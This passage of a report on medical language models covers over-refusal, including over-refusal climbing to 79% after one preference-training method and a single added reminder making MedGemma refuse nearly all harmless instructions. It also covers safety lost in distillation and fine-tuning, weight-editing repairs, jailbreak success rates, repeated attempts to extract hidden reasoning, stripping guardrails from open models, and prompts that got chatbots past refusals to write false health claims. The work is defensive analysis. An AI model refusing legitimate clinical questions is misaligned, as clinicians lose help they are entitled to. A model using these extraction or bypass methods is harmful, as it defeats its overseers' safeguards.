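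The choice of judge affected the outcome. Meditron-8B's own judgments understated how strict it had become, so a developer relying on them would have missed much of the problem. Using Llama-3.2-3B as the judge partly corrected the over-refusal. Fine-tuning that judge to imitate GPT-4o-mini produced higher safety scores but also more wrongful refusals. Nghiem and colleagues recommend human oversight throughout and suggest weighting safety and over-refusal differently for different products. Developers could reasonably put more weight on over-refusal in a tool for hospital toxicologists than in a public chatbot.

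### Editing the weights without retraining

A supplier who has already finished a medical model may be able to repair it without further training. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the refusal direction r from the starting model and write it into the fine-tuned model's weights. They call the method SPECTRA. It replaces a weight matrix W with

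W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

To build Π, they run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and find the directions in which the matrix's output is most active. Multiplying by Π discards everything outside those directions. The number α controls the strength of the edit. If the matrix originally produced an output h, it now produces

h′ = h + α (rᵀ Π h) r

The term in brackets is a single number, and a large value pushes the model towards refusing. It should be large when the output resembles outputs for harmful prompts, and close to zero for most ordinary requests.

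The researchers tested SPECTRA on a medical model built on Llama-2-7B-Chat and a released Meditron model built on Gemma-2-9B. Each table cell shows the result before and after the edit.

| Measure | Medical Llama-2 | Medical Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, medical requests | 28.8% → 11.6% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Unsafe answers, 100 general requests | 0% → 0% | 1% → 0% |
| MedMCQA accuracy | 41.7% → 41.7% | 52.5% → 52.5% |
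| PubMedQA accuracy | 77.5% → 77.5% | 95.5% → 95.5% |

SPECTRA removed well over half of the unsafe medical answers with no measured loss of medical accuracy. Automated jailbreak attacks also succeeded less often against the edited models. For the medical Gemma model, success rates across three attacks fell from 36–69% to 0–7%. The 100 general requests came from AdvBench and did not reveal most of the safety loss, as with Budathoki and colleagues' Gemma student.

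The starting model's refusal direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's own. In a simpler version of the edit on the medical Llama, one automated attack succeeded 31% of the time with no edit, 25% with the fine-tuned model's direction and 4% with the starting model's. Chhabra and colleagues attribute the difference to how selectively each direction responds to harmful prompts just before the answer begins. Suppliers therefore have a reason to keep a copy of the starting model.

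They also sent the models 1,000 harmless general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The edit raised the share of wrongful refusals by 0.2 percentage points for the medical Llama and 0.3 for the medical Gemma. An older technique that adds a refusal direction to every input raised it by 98.5 and 88.9 points. SPECTRA clearly doesn't make the models refuse everything, but these prompts don't test the emergency doctor's question, which shares much of its vocabulary with a harmful request and so is more likely than an ordinary instruction to trigger the edit. Unchanged exam scores don't show that the models would answer that question either, since choosing an option is a different task from answering a doctor in free text.

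The reported benefit may also be somewhat overstated. Chhabra and colleagues adjusted α and the number of directions in Π separately for each model. If they used the test prompts to choose these values, the edit would probably work less well on new prompts. The benefit also varied by model. For a Llama model trained on financial text, unsafe answers to financial requests fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%.

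### What each method requires

Which method to use depends first on whether the starting model could refuse. Three of the methods preserve or amplify existing refusals, so they would be little help to a supplier who started from a base model.

| Method | Starting model | Safety data | Access | Measured effect on medical usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the training data | Base or instruct | Harmful prompts with suitable responses | Ability to fine-tune | None measured by Zhang and colleagues |
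| RefusalGuard | Must already refuse | Prompts for locating the refusal directions | Weights and activations | 1.7 points less MedQA accuracy than LoRA |
| SafeSteer | Must already refuse | 100 harmful prompts for training, and 320 prompts for finding the direction | Weights and activations | None measured |
| Iterative preference training | Tested on instruct models | Thousands of prompts graded for harm, and a judge model | Weights, or a service that offers preference training | Over-refusal up from 17% to 79% in the worst reported case |
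| SPECTRA | Must already refuse, and must still be available | Harmful and harmless prompts, without answers | Weights of both models | No change on two medical exams |

SPECTRA has the most relevant evidence for a supplier who fine-tunes an instruct model, because its developers tested it on finished medical models with harmful medical requests. RefusalGuard has a direct comparison on medical training data, but its conflicting harm ratings need an explanation. A supplier who started from a base model would have to teach refusals through training data or preference pairs, and would need to watch closely for over-refusal. Someone who can only upload training examples to another company's fine-tuning service may be limited to changing the data. Nobody seems to have compared all five methods on the same medical student model, so their reported rates are weak evidence of which works best.

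All of these methods also depend on a developer who wants to keep the refusals. The owner of a teacher model can't apply RefusalGuard to a student that someone else is training, and an unauthorised copier can delete any refusals from the teacher's answers before training on them. If a developer restores a medical model's refusals and releases its weights, anyone who fine-tunes the model can weaken the refusals again, by accident or on purpose.

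## What the provider of a teacher model can do

A company that sells access to a teacher model can't control how a customer trains a student model, but it can monitor queries and decide how to respond. Queries meant for distillation are hard to identify because a medical model can be trained on answers to ordinary medical questions. A question about which drugs to avoid in kidney failure could come from a trainee doctor revising for an exam, a clinician checking a prescription, or a developer collecting training data. The right answer is the same for all three, and refusing to give it would harm the trainee and the clinician.

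Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has met this problem in biology. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, work that could produce either painkillers or poisons. The company concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent from such technical requests, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted user programmes. The provider of a medical model could likewise verify that a customer is a hospital or a registered company. The hospital supplier would pass that check honestly, because it establishes who is asking but not what they will do with the answers.

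### Patterns across accounts

A provider can look for signs of distillation across thousands of questions that no single question would show. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists the main signs as huge volumes of requests aimed at a few abilities, highly repetitive prompts, and content that would be valuable for training. The company also looks for accounts that seem to be acting together.

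These signs are clearest in large campaigns. In that February post, Anthropic attributed to three Chinese laboratories more than 16 million exchanges made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Jahan and Sun sent 48,000 questions, less than a third of the number in the smallest of these campaigns. A hospital group with 500 clinicians who each asked five questions a day would send as many in under three weeks.

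A provider may be able to detect distillation better from the content of the questions than from their number, because it could recognise questions from published exam datasets. But a match would not prove distillation, since developers also send those questions to measure a model's accuracy before they buy access.

Account patterns can justify an investigation or a suspension, but they can't prove that anyone trained a model. A suspension doesn't recover the answers already collected, and it may not stop the collection. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

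### Returning less

A provider can withhold token probabilities, as Jahan and Sun recommend, but black-box distillation works without them. Query limits make data collection slower and more expensive, but they also slow a busy hospital's use of the model.

Jahan and Sun also suggest varying the teacher's refusals at random to make them harder for students to learn. This is an odd remedy for the problem they describe, because by their account their student had no refusals to copy, and a student that did receive some would become less safe if it couldn't learn from them.

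A provider could instead alter the text. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) adjust a model's token probabilities to make its written reasoning much less useful for training, while trying to preserve the model's own performance. The provider of a medical model would need to look beyond average performance, since a small change of wording can alter a dose or drop a warning. The method would also make the text less useful to customers who have permission to train on it. Even if a student model learns less medicine, it won't necessarily refuse more requests.

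### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Providers often hide the trace and show only a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, explains that traces are especially valuable for training because they can contain information missing from the final answer. OpenAI also warns that a student can gain its teacher's advanced capabilities without the safeguards. For example, a student trained on harmless answers about coding and defensive security might learn skills that also help an attacker.

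To measure what reasoning traces add, OpenAI trained students from the same pretrained model on a teacher's work. Some students received the exact traces, and others received only the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use that a user normally sees. After supervised fine-tuning, the students with exact traces usually performed better on cyber tasks. That advantage shrank with further training, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The exact traces then helped only when students could use the most computing power tested. With less computing power, the other students did better. OpenAI takes the results as a sign that hiding reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capability. The results also suggest that visible output is a good substitute in some conditions.

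OpenAI tested how well it could keep reasoning traces hidden from automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning from the current request, success fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that these figures combine results from six attacking models. It says the defences were training the model to refuse such requests, using classifiers to check prompts and answers, and limiting the reuse of reasoning elsewhere. The model and its safeguards changed together, so these totals don't show which defence mattered most.

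These are internal measurements, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated them. One method can also work reliably even when the average is near zero. Anthropic describes a laboratory that tried more than 12,000 different requests for Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory reused the successful ones in a larger campaign.

OpenAI's results concern cyber capability, not medicine. Its comparison of students trained on reasoning traces with students trained on visible output doesn't measure whether either group refused harmful requests, so it doesn't test the claim about lost safeguards. Hiding the reasoning wouldn't have prevented Jahan and Sun's result, because their student trained on Meditron's ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues' students also became less safe without seeing their teacher's reasoning.

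### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model slightly favours one half when it picks a token. A reader won't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If g of n tokens are favoured, the test statistic is

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Ordinary text of 400 tokens should contain about 200 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of 10. A text with 240 has z = 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 texts. The test needs a fairly long passage with some freedom of wording, so it does not work on an answer that is only an option letter or a drug and its dose.

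Finding the provider's watermark in an answer is good evidence that the provider's model wrote it, but the watermark is harder to find in a student model's own answers. Jahan and Sun write that watermarks degrade when someone paraphrases the text or trains a student on it, but they don't measure by how much. Some trace might survive, since the student models in Tang and Yen's study picked up a disposition from small differences in their teachers' wording. Even a clear match would show only that the student had trained on watermarked text, perhaps text that somebody else had published. It wouldn't show whether the developer had permission or whether the student refuses harmful requests.

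### DistillGuard++

Jahan and Sun combine several of these ideas in their prototype detector, DistillGuard++, which has four components.

| Component | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Behavioural probes | Whether a suspect model still refuses prompts that the teacher refuses, including some with rare or invented names |
| Prompt analysis | How varied a customer's questions are, and how their subjects change over time |
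| Refusal wording | Whether a model overuses a few stock refusals, which might indicate imitation |
| Comparison with the teacher | How far a suspect model's answers to harmful prompts differ from those of a safety-tuned teacher |

When the system flags a customer, it can limit their queries, isolate the account or moderate its traffic. Jahan and Sun call the system "lightweight and effective", but they report no test of it and give no detection or false-positive rate.

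The researchers' own experiment suggests that some components would work poorly. On the handwritten prompts, the starting model's safety verdicts differed from the teacher's more often than the student's did, although the starting model had never trained on the teacher's answers. A detector that treated disagreement as a sign of copying would have rated the starting model as more suspicious than the student. The student also abstained only three times, too few to measure how varied its refusals are. The probes could show that a model is unsafe but not that it was copied, because an ordinary base model would fail them too. One warning sign that Jahan and Sun suggest for prompt analysis is a harmful subject, but the student's training questions were harmless.

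They also propose planting markers, such as fictional medical entities, in the text that student models train on. A provider can't tell which customers are collecting training data, so a clinician might receive an answer that mentions a drug or disease that doesn't exist.

The missing false-positive rate matters because copiers are probably rare. If π is the share of customers who are copying, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the chance that a flagged customer is a copier is

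πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 customers are copying its model, and the detector catches 90% of them while flagging only 1% of the others. It would flag 9 copiers and about 100 innocent customers, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. Acting on the flags automatically could restrict a hospital's access, so the provider would need people to review them first.

### Public accusations and commercial interests

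The known distillation campaigns are far larger than any medical experiment has needed. In its September report, Anthropic says it has disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. It now attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, compared with 28.8 million in its earlier accusation.

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". According to MeriTalk, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies also believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, according to *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026),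 an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day as baseless. In a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use and said that American developers have distilled Chinese models. It also accused the US security agencies of intervening on behalf of private commercial interests.

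No public case seems to involve a medical model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported a student model built for clinical use, and Anthropic lists the targets as coding, data analysis, reasoning, and tasks in which a model uses tools or works on its own. But general models also answer medical questions, so the copied abilities could include medical ones.

Providers have a commercial interest in opposing distillation because it helps competitors build cheaper rivals. Anthropic also cites the campaigns in its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they impose new restrictions. The providers' interest doesn't make their claims false, and ordinary use would not easily explain millions of similar requests from fraudulent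 accounts. But outsiders can't check who sent them. Anthropic says in the same February post that it identified the laboratories from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies, and it didn't publish the underlying records. OpenAI connects people linked to Moonshot with a campaign in July but isn't sure that all the accounts belonged to one actor, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced its Kimi K3 model.

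Evidence that someone copied a model also does not show that the copy is unsafe. In February, Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and by September it wrote that the safeguards "do not transfer". The February post reports no safety tests of the accused laboratories' models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for large AI developers, is more careful. It warns of misuse if someone copies capabilities without the matching safety measures. Tang and Yen's results support the view that a student may not inherit its teacher's refusals. But a laboratory can add its own safety tuning after distillation, so only tests of the finished model can show how safe it is.

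The focus on foreign rivals also leaves out the hospital supplier. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, defines adversarial distillation as unauthorised extraction for the benefit of a foreign adversary, and counts the distillation tools that providers sell to customers as legitimate. A supplier who uses such a tool falls outside the definition even if its student model stops refusing harmful requests altogether. Detecting unauthorised extraction does not help that customer. The provider could instead include refusals of harmful medical requests in the training data, and require a safety test of the finished student as a condition of permission. Jahan and Sun suggest going further and training the student to predict refusal labels or safety scores as well as text.

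### When anyone can download the teacher

None of these measures would have protected Meditron-7B, because its weights are public. Someone who runs a teacher on their own computer has no account to monitor or suspend. They can read every token probability and any reasoning the model writes. They can also leave out a watermark of the kind described above, because it is in the program that picks the tokens, not in the weights. DistillGuard++ would have no customer queries to analyse. Its probes could still test a suspect student that was available online, but they wouldn't show which teacher it came from.

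A licence can forbid training on the model's answers, which may give the provider a legal claim if it discovers a breach. But someone with the weights can fine-tune the teacher directly instead of training a student. Providers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a provider who wants to monitor queries or hide reasoning has to offer the model as a hosted service instead of releasing its weights.

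## Deciding whether and how to release a clinical model

The hospital supplier faces the same choice once it has trained its own student model. It has to decide whether the model is safe enough for a hospital to use, and whether publishing the weights would make unsafe copies easier to build. The answers can differ because a model that refuses every harmful request in testing can lose those refusals as soon as someone else fine-tunes it. Publishing a model with few refusals may also add little to what anyone can already download, even if the model is unfit for a hospital.

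### A test before deployment

The supplier should test the student and its starting model on the same harmful requests and the same legitimate clinical questions that resemble them. If the student began as a base model, the supplier should also test the matching instruct release, because a hospital could use that instead.

The supplier could write the legitimate questions using a method from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. Nakao and Takemoto kept each harmless instruction close to its harmful original in length and structure, and ruled out just adding "do not". In a medical test, a request about poisoning someone unnoticed could become a doctor's question about recognising the same poisoning. A model that reacts only to the name of the poison would treat both questions the same way and get one of them wrong.

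Such pairs would also help a supplier choose between versions of its own model. The robot study found no overall link between refusing harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, versions that carried out fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlations of −0.89 and −0.82, each from only seven models).

A plain refusal may be the wrong answer to someone in crisis, so the test should also measure whether the model offers safe help. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* describes two scores. One measures whether a refusal really withholds the dangerous information, and the other measures whether the answer directs the person to something safe. In the main results for 15 models, the two scores never differ by more than three points, so the judge model may have struggled to distinguish the two qualities, and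 clinicians would probably do better.

*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that clinicians can review answers on a large scale. Pairs of specialists graded more than 4,500 diagnoses and answers about patient records from seven AI systems. The researchers first converted the answers to plain text, replaced the systems' names with codes and shuffled the order to hide which system had written each one. Cohen's kappa for the specialists' agreement (0 for chance, 1 for perfect) was 0.90 for diagnoses and 0.85 for answers about records. The supplier could use the same procedure on a sample of answers, including those to every prompt on which the judge model rated the student and the starting model differently.

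The test should use the exact model files, chat template, standing instructions and filters that the hospital will use. Any later change to these requires a new test, because adding one reminder made MedGemma-4B refuse nearly all harmless instructions. A supplier that plans to publish the weights should also test without the template and filters, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

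If the deployed model picks its words at random, the supplier should send each harmful prompt several times. If a prompt gets an unsafe answer on 5% of attempts, the chance of getting at least one unsafe answer in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### How many prompts the test needs

A small test with no failures proves less than it seems to. If a model's true unsafe-answer rate is p, the chance that it gives no unsafe answers to n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound:

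p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model gives no unsafe answers to 50 harmful test prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 5.8%, so it could still answer about one harmful request in 17 unsafely. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure.

The same formula applies to the clinicians' sample. Suppose the judge model labels 95% of the student's answers safe, and clinicians read a random 100 of those and find nothing wrong. Up to 3% of the answers labeled safe could still be unsafe, so the student's true rate of unsafe answers could be nearly 8% instead of 5%.

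Comparing two models takes more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, with separate prompts for each model, the supplier needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

prompts per model. For a rise from 5% to 10%, this gives about 430. For a rise from 5% to 7%, it gives about 2,200. Fifty prompts per model would reliably detect only a very large rise, from 5% to about 24%.

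Sending both models the same prompts usually reduces the number. If d is the share of prompts on which their verdicts differ and δ is the rise, the supplier needs about

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

Suppose 6% of the prompts get an unsafe answer from the student but not the starting model, and 1% get one from the starting model but not the student. Then d is 0.07, δ is 0.05, and about 220 shared prompts are enough. These must be distinct requests, not rewordings. The supplier needs about as many legitimate questions to detect a similar rise in over-refusal.

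None of these figures covers variation between training runs, which can be large. A supplier that trains five students can see whether its method gives consistent results, but it shouldn't pick the student that scored safest and report that same score. If all five had a true rate of 10% and their sampling errors on 400 prompts were independent, the lowest measured rate would average about 8.3%. Testing the chosen student on a fresh set of prompts would give a fairer estimate.

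### What counts as a pass

It isn't enough for the test to find no significant difference between the student and the starting model, because a very small test will seldom find one. The supplier should instead decide beforehand how large a rise it would accept, and then check that the upper bound for the rise is below that limit. If only the student was unsafe on b of n shared prompts, and only the starting model on c, an approximate upper 95% bound is

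(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Suppose the limit is three percentage points. With 500 prompts, b = 12 and c = 5, the measured rise is 1.4 points and the bound is 2.8, so the student passes. With 50 prompts, b = 2 and c = 1, the rise is 2 points but the bound is 7.7, so the student fails. Neither difference is statistically significant.

The supplier also needs to limit how often the student gives unsafe answers. UltraMedical was about as safe as the Llama base release on MedHarm, but both gave unsafe answers to about 60% of requests. Clinicians should help set the limit, which should depend on the harm the model could enable. Helping with a covert poisoning is far worse than being too enthusiastic about a herbal remedy, but a single overall rate would count them equally.

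### What a model card should disclose

A model card is the document that developers publish with a model to describe its origins, uses and limits. For a distilled clinical model, the card should cover at least the following.

| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Teacher | Its name and version, the instructions it received, and whether its owner permits training on its answers |
| Starting model | The exact release, including whether it was base or instruct |
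| Training data | Sources, number of examples, filters, and whether the data includes refusals or the developer removed them |
| Training | LoRA or full fine-tuning, the number of runs, and how the developer chose the released one |
| Safety changes | Counts of unsafe answers and over-refusals for the student and the starting model, with the clinicians' findings |
| Test conditions | Judge model, chat template, standing instructions, and any filters outside the weights |
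| Gaps | Languages, kinds of request and lengths of conversation that nobody tested |

The second row would take one line to write, and its absence explains much of the uncertainty about Jahan and Sun's student model. Conflicting entries create the same uncertainty about UltraMedical. Counts are better than percentages because readers can calculate error margins from them, and the number of prompts on which the two models differed is especially useful.

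The model card doesn't need to include harmful prompts or the answers to them. The MedHarm team plans to give its data to qualified researchers on request, which limits misuse and makes it less likely that developers will train on the test. Most readers then can't check the results themselves, so the supplier should let at least one outside group run the test.

### Hosted service, restricted weights or open weights

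The supplier could run the model itself and sell access, give the weights to approved hospitals and researchers under contract, or publish the weights.

| | Hosted service | Restricted weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can fine-tune the model | The supplier, and customers if it allows them to | Approved recipients | Anyone |
| Who runs the filters | The supplier | The hospital, as its contract requires | Each user, if they want to |
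| Where patient data goes | To the supplier or its cloud company | It can stay in the hospital | It can stay in the hospital |
| What happens after a fault | The supplier corrects the model for every customer | The supplier can contact every recipient | Faulty copies may stay in use |
| Who can study the weights | The supplier | Approved researchers | Anyone |

Privacy is a strong reason for a hospital to want a model's weights. Yang and colleagues write that proprietary models such as GPT usually run in the cloud and can't meet requirements to keep medical data on site. They report that by May 2025, more than 820 hospitals in China had deployed DeepSeek, whose weights are public. A hospital that runs a model locally need not send patient records to another company, but this doesn't guarantee privacy, since the hospital must secure its own machines.

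A hospital with its own copy also controls when the model changes. The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it or update it, and after an update the hospital's earlier safety test may no longer apply. Fine-tuning an open model can be cheap, although the hospital has to pay for computers and staff to run them.

The hospital may not lose accuracy by choosing an open model. Yang and colleagues gave their seven systems the admission notes of 47 real patients. DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o each got 30 diagnoses fully right (64%), and the differences among all seven systems were not statistically significant. With only 47 patients, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

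Open weights also allow independent testing. Researchers had to download UltraMedical and II-Medical to compare them with other models, and they need a model's weights to examine its refusal direction. Publishing the weights lets outsiders look for problems that the supplier missed or would rather not report.

Releasing the weights only to approved users gives hospitals the same privacy and control as open weights, and approved researchers can still study the model. This looks like the better default for a supplier whose customers are all hospitals. But it excludes clinics and researchers that can't get approval, and one leaked copy would make the model available to anyone. The case for fully open weights is strongest when the excluded clinics and researchers would gain a lot and the model would be little help to someone who wants to do harm.

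### What a new release adds to the risk

The added risk of releasing a model is the difference between what people could do with it and what they can already do. People have made thousands of altered open models that lack their original safety tuning, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

Even unaltered models may have weak safeguards. Yang and colleagues asked each system 50 times to write a convincing false or misleading health claim, supported by two references. If a system declined, they tried up to three more prompts designed to get round the refusal. DeepSeek-V3 complied in all 50 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 49. The most resistant system, the reasoning version of GPT-4o in Microsoft's Copilot, still refused in 15 cases. Across all seven systems, 36% of the requests succeeded at the first attempt and another 50% after further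 attempts. Of the 600 references in the resulting texts, 336 were to publications that don't exist.

The GPT models resisted better in Copilot than in ChatGPT, which the researchers attribute to extra safeguards in Microsoft's service. A hospital can therefore improve on a model's own refusals by adding filters. The results also describe whole services, not just models, so a hospital that runs DeepSeek on its own machines, without any filters DeepSeek's service may have, might see even fewer refusals.

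The refusal figures are less precise than they would be if the 50 requests to each system had all used different claims. The researchers chose one claim for each of 14 medical specialties and reused it for every patient record from that specialty. Some claims, such as that coffee is bad for the heart, aren't clearly true or false, so a model that argues for them hasn't obviously done anything dangerous. The study also didn't test requests for help with self-harm or poisoning.

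The tests took place in February and March 2025, and newer models may be safer. In MedHarm, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave unsafe answers to 7.8% of the requests. But the older weights are still available. People who want an open model that diagnoses well and rarely refuses to write false health claims have been able to download DeepSeek-R1 since early 2025, so a small clinical model with similar weaknesses would give them little that they don't already have.

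The new model could still add risk. DeepSeek-R1 is too large for an ordinary computer, but an 8-billion-parameter student could run on one. A clinical model might also contain more knowledge of drugs and poisons than other models of its size. Before publishing the weights, the supplier could have specialists privately compare the student with the strongest open models that run on the same hardware, scoring how accurate and complete their dangerous answers are. The supplier should assume that someone will remove the student's refusals, and so compare versions of all the models with refusals removed. If the student's dangerous answers are no more accurate or complete than the other models', even an unsafe copy would add little risk.

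When developers judge each release by comparing the model with what is already available, every release raises the baseline for the next. Ten releases could each add very little risk but together add a lot. A developer can partly avoid this by also comparing its model with a fixed reference, such as the best open model from two years earlier.

Refusals are worth keeping even in an open model that anyone can alter. Most people will probably use the model as they downloaded it, including patients in distress who don't know how to change its weights.

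### European rules

No rule or licence discussed here specifically requires a developer to test a model's refusals after ordinary fine-tuning, though some of the more general duties could lead a developer to do so.

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission interprets in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, they have to document only their changes and the new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

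A typical medical student model would be far below the threshold. The lowest figure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². Jahan and Sun's 16 hours on one A100 graphics card would come to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations at the card's full rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1/1,850 of that figure.

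The Act requires adversarial testing for models with systemic risk, which the Commission presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who modified such a model heavily enough to become its provider would also have to do this testing, but the hospital supplier would be far from meeting that condition.

The EU AI Act sets separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which include AI-enabled medical devices, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and to test the systems against metrics defined in advance. Harmful requests to a medical chatbot are easy to foresee, so testing whether it refuses them would be a natural way to meet this duty, but Article 9 doesn't mention refusal tests.

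The high-risk rules don't yet apply because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than the original. For stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, the rules apply from 2 December 2027.

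A clinical model that counts as a device has to meet the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Whether it counts depends on what its manufacturer intends it for. A product sold to help diagnose patients would normally qualify, while weights published for research might not. The regulation, which dates from 2017, requires risk management and software validation in general terms and doesn't mention refusals.

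Suppliers also can't be sure which rules they will face in 2028, because the EU may change how the AI Act applies to medical devices. At present, the Act's requirements come on top of a device's own conformity assessment, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) describes. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework instead. Germany's TÜV association, which represents testing companies with a commercial interest in testing requirements, warned in September that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act, according to *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026).

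### American guidance and MedGemma's licence

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out four criteria that software for clinical decisions must meet to fall outside device regulation. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, it must support a health professional's decisions without replacing their judgement, and it must let the professional check the basis for each recommendation. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device.

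The fourth criterion also excludes software for urgent decisions, because the professional wouldn't have time to check. A model meant to advise an emergency doctor on a possible overdose would therefore probably count as a device, even if the same model would be exempt when used to plan routine care.

For exempt software, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the results of clinical validation. This overlaps with a good model card, but neither the criteria nor the recommendations include a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't set out the requirements for software that is a device. The FDA could ask how a device responds to harmful requests when it reviews that device.

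A licence can apply to developers who are beyond regulators' reach. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), which cover MedGemma, define "Model Derivative" to include a model trained on MedGemma's output to perform similarly to it. The licence therefore covers a black-box student even if its developer never used MedGemma's weights. Anyone who distributes the student, including as a hosted service, must pass on Google's restrictions on use, supply a copy of the terms, mark modified files, and seek approval from health regulators where applicable. The terms don't require any safety test and make users responsible for deciding whether a model is suitable.

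Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans attempts to circumvent safety filters. A supplier that accidentally weakens refusals by training on harmless exam answers hasn't attempted this. But the policy also forbids developers to let others use a derivative to generate content that encourages self-harm, and a supplier can't judge how likely such use is without testing the student's refusals.

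Google lets developers add conditions to a derivative model if those conditions don't conflict with Google's own terms. The supplier could therefore require anyone who fine-tunes its student model to repeat the refusal test and publish the results before distributing a new version. It could ask each recipient for those results if it restricted access to the weights, but it might never learn that a new version exists if the weights were open.
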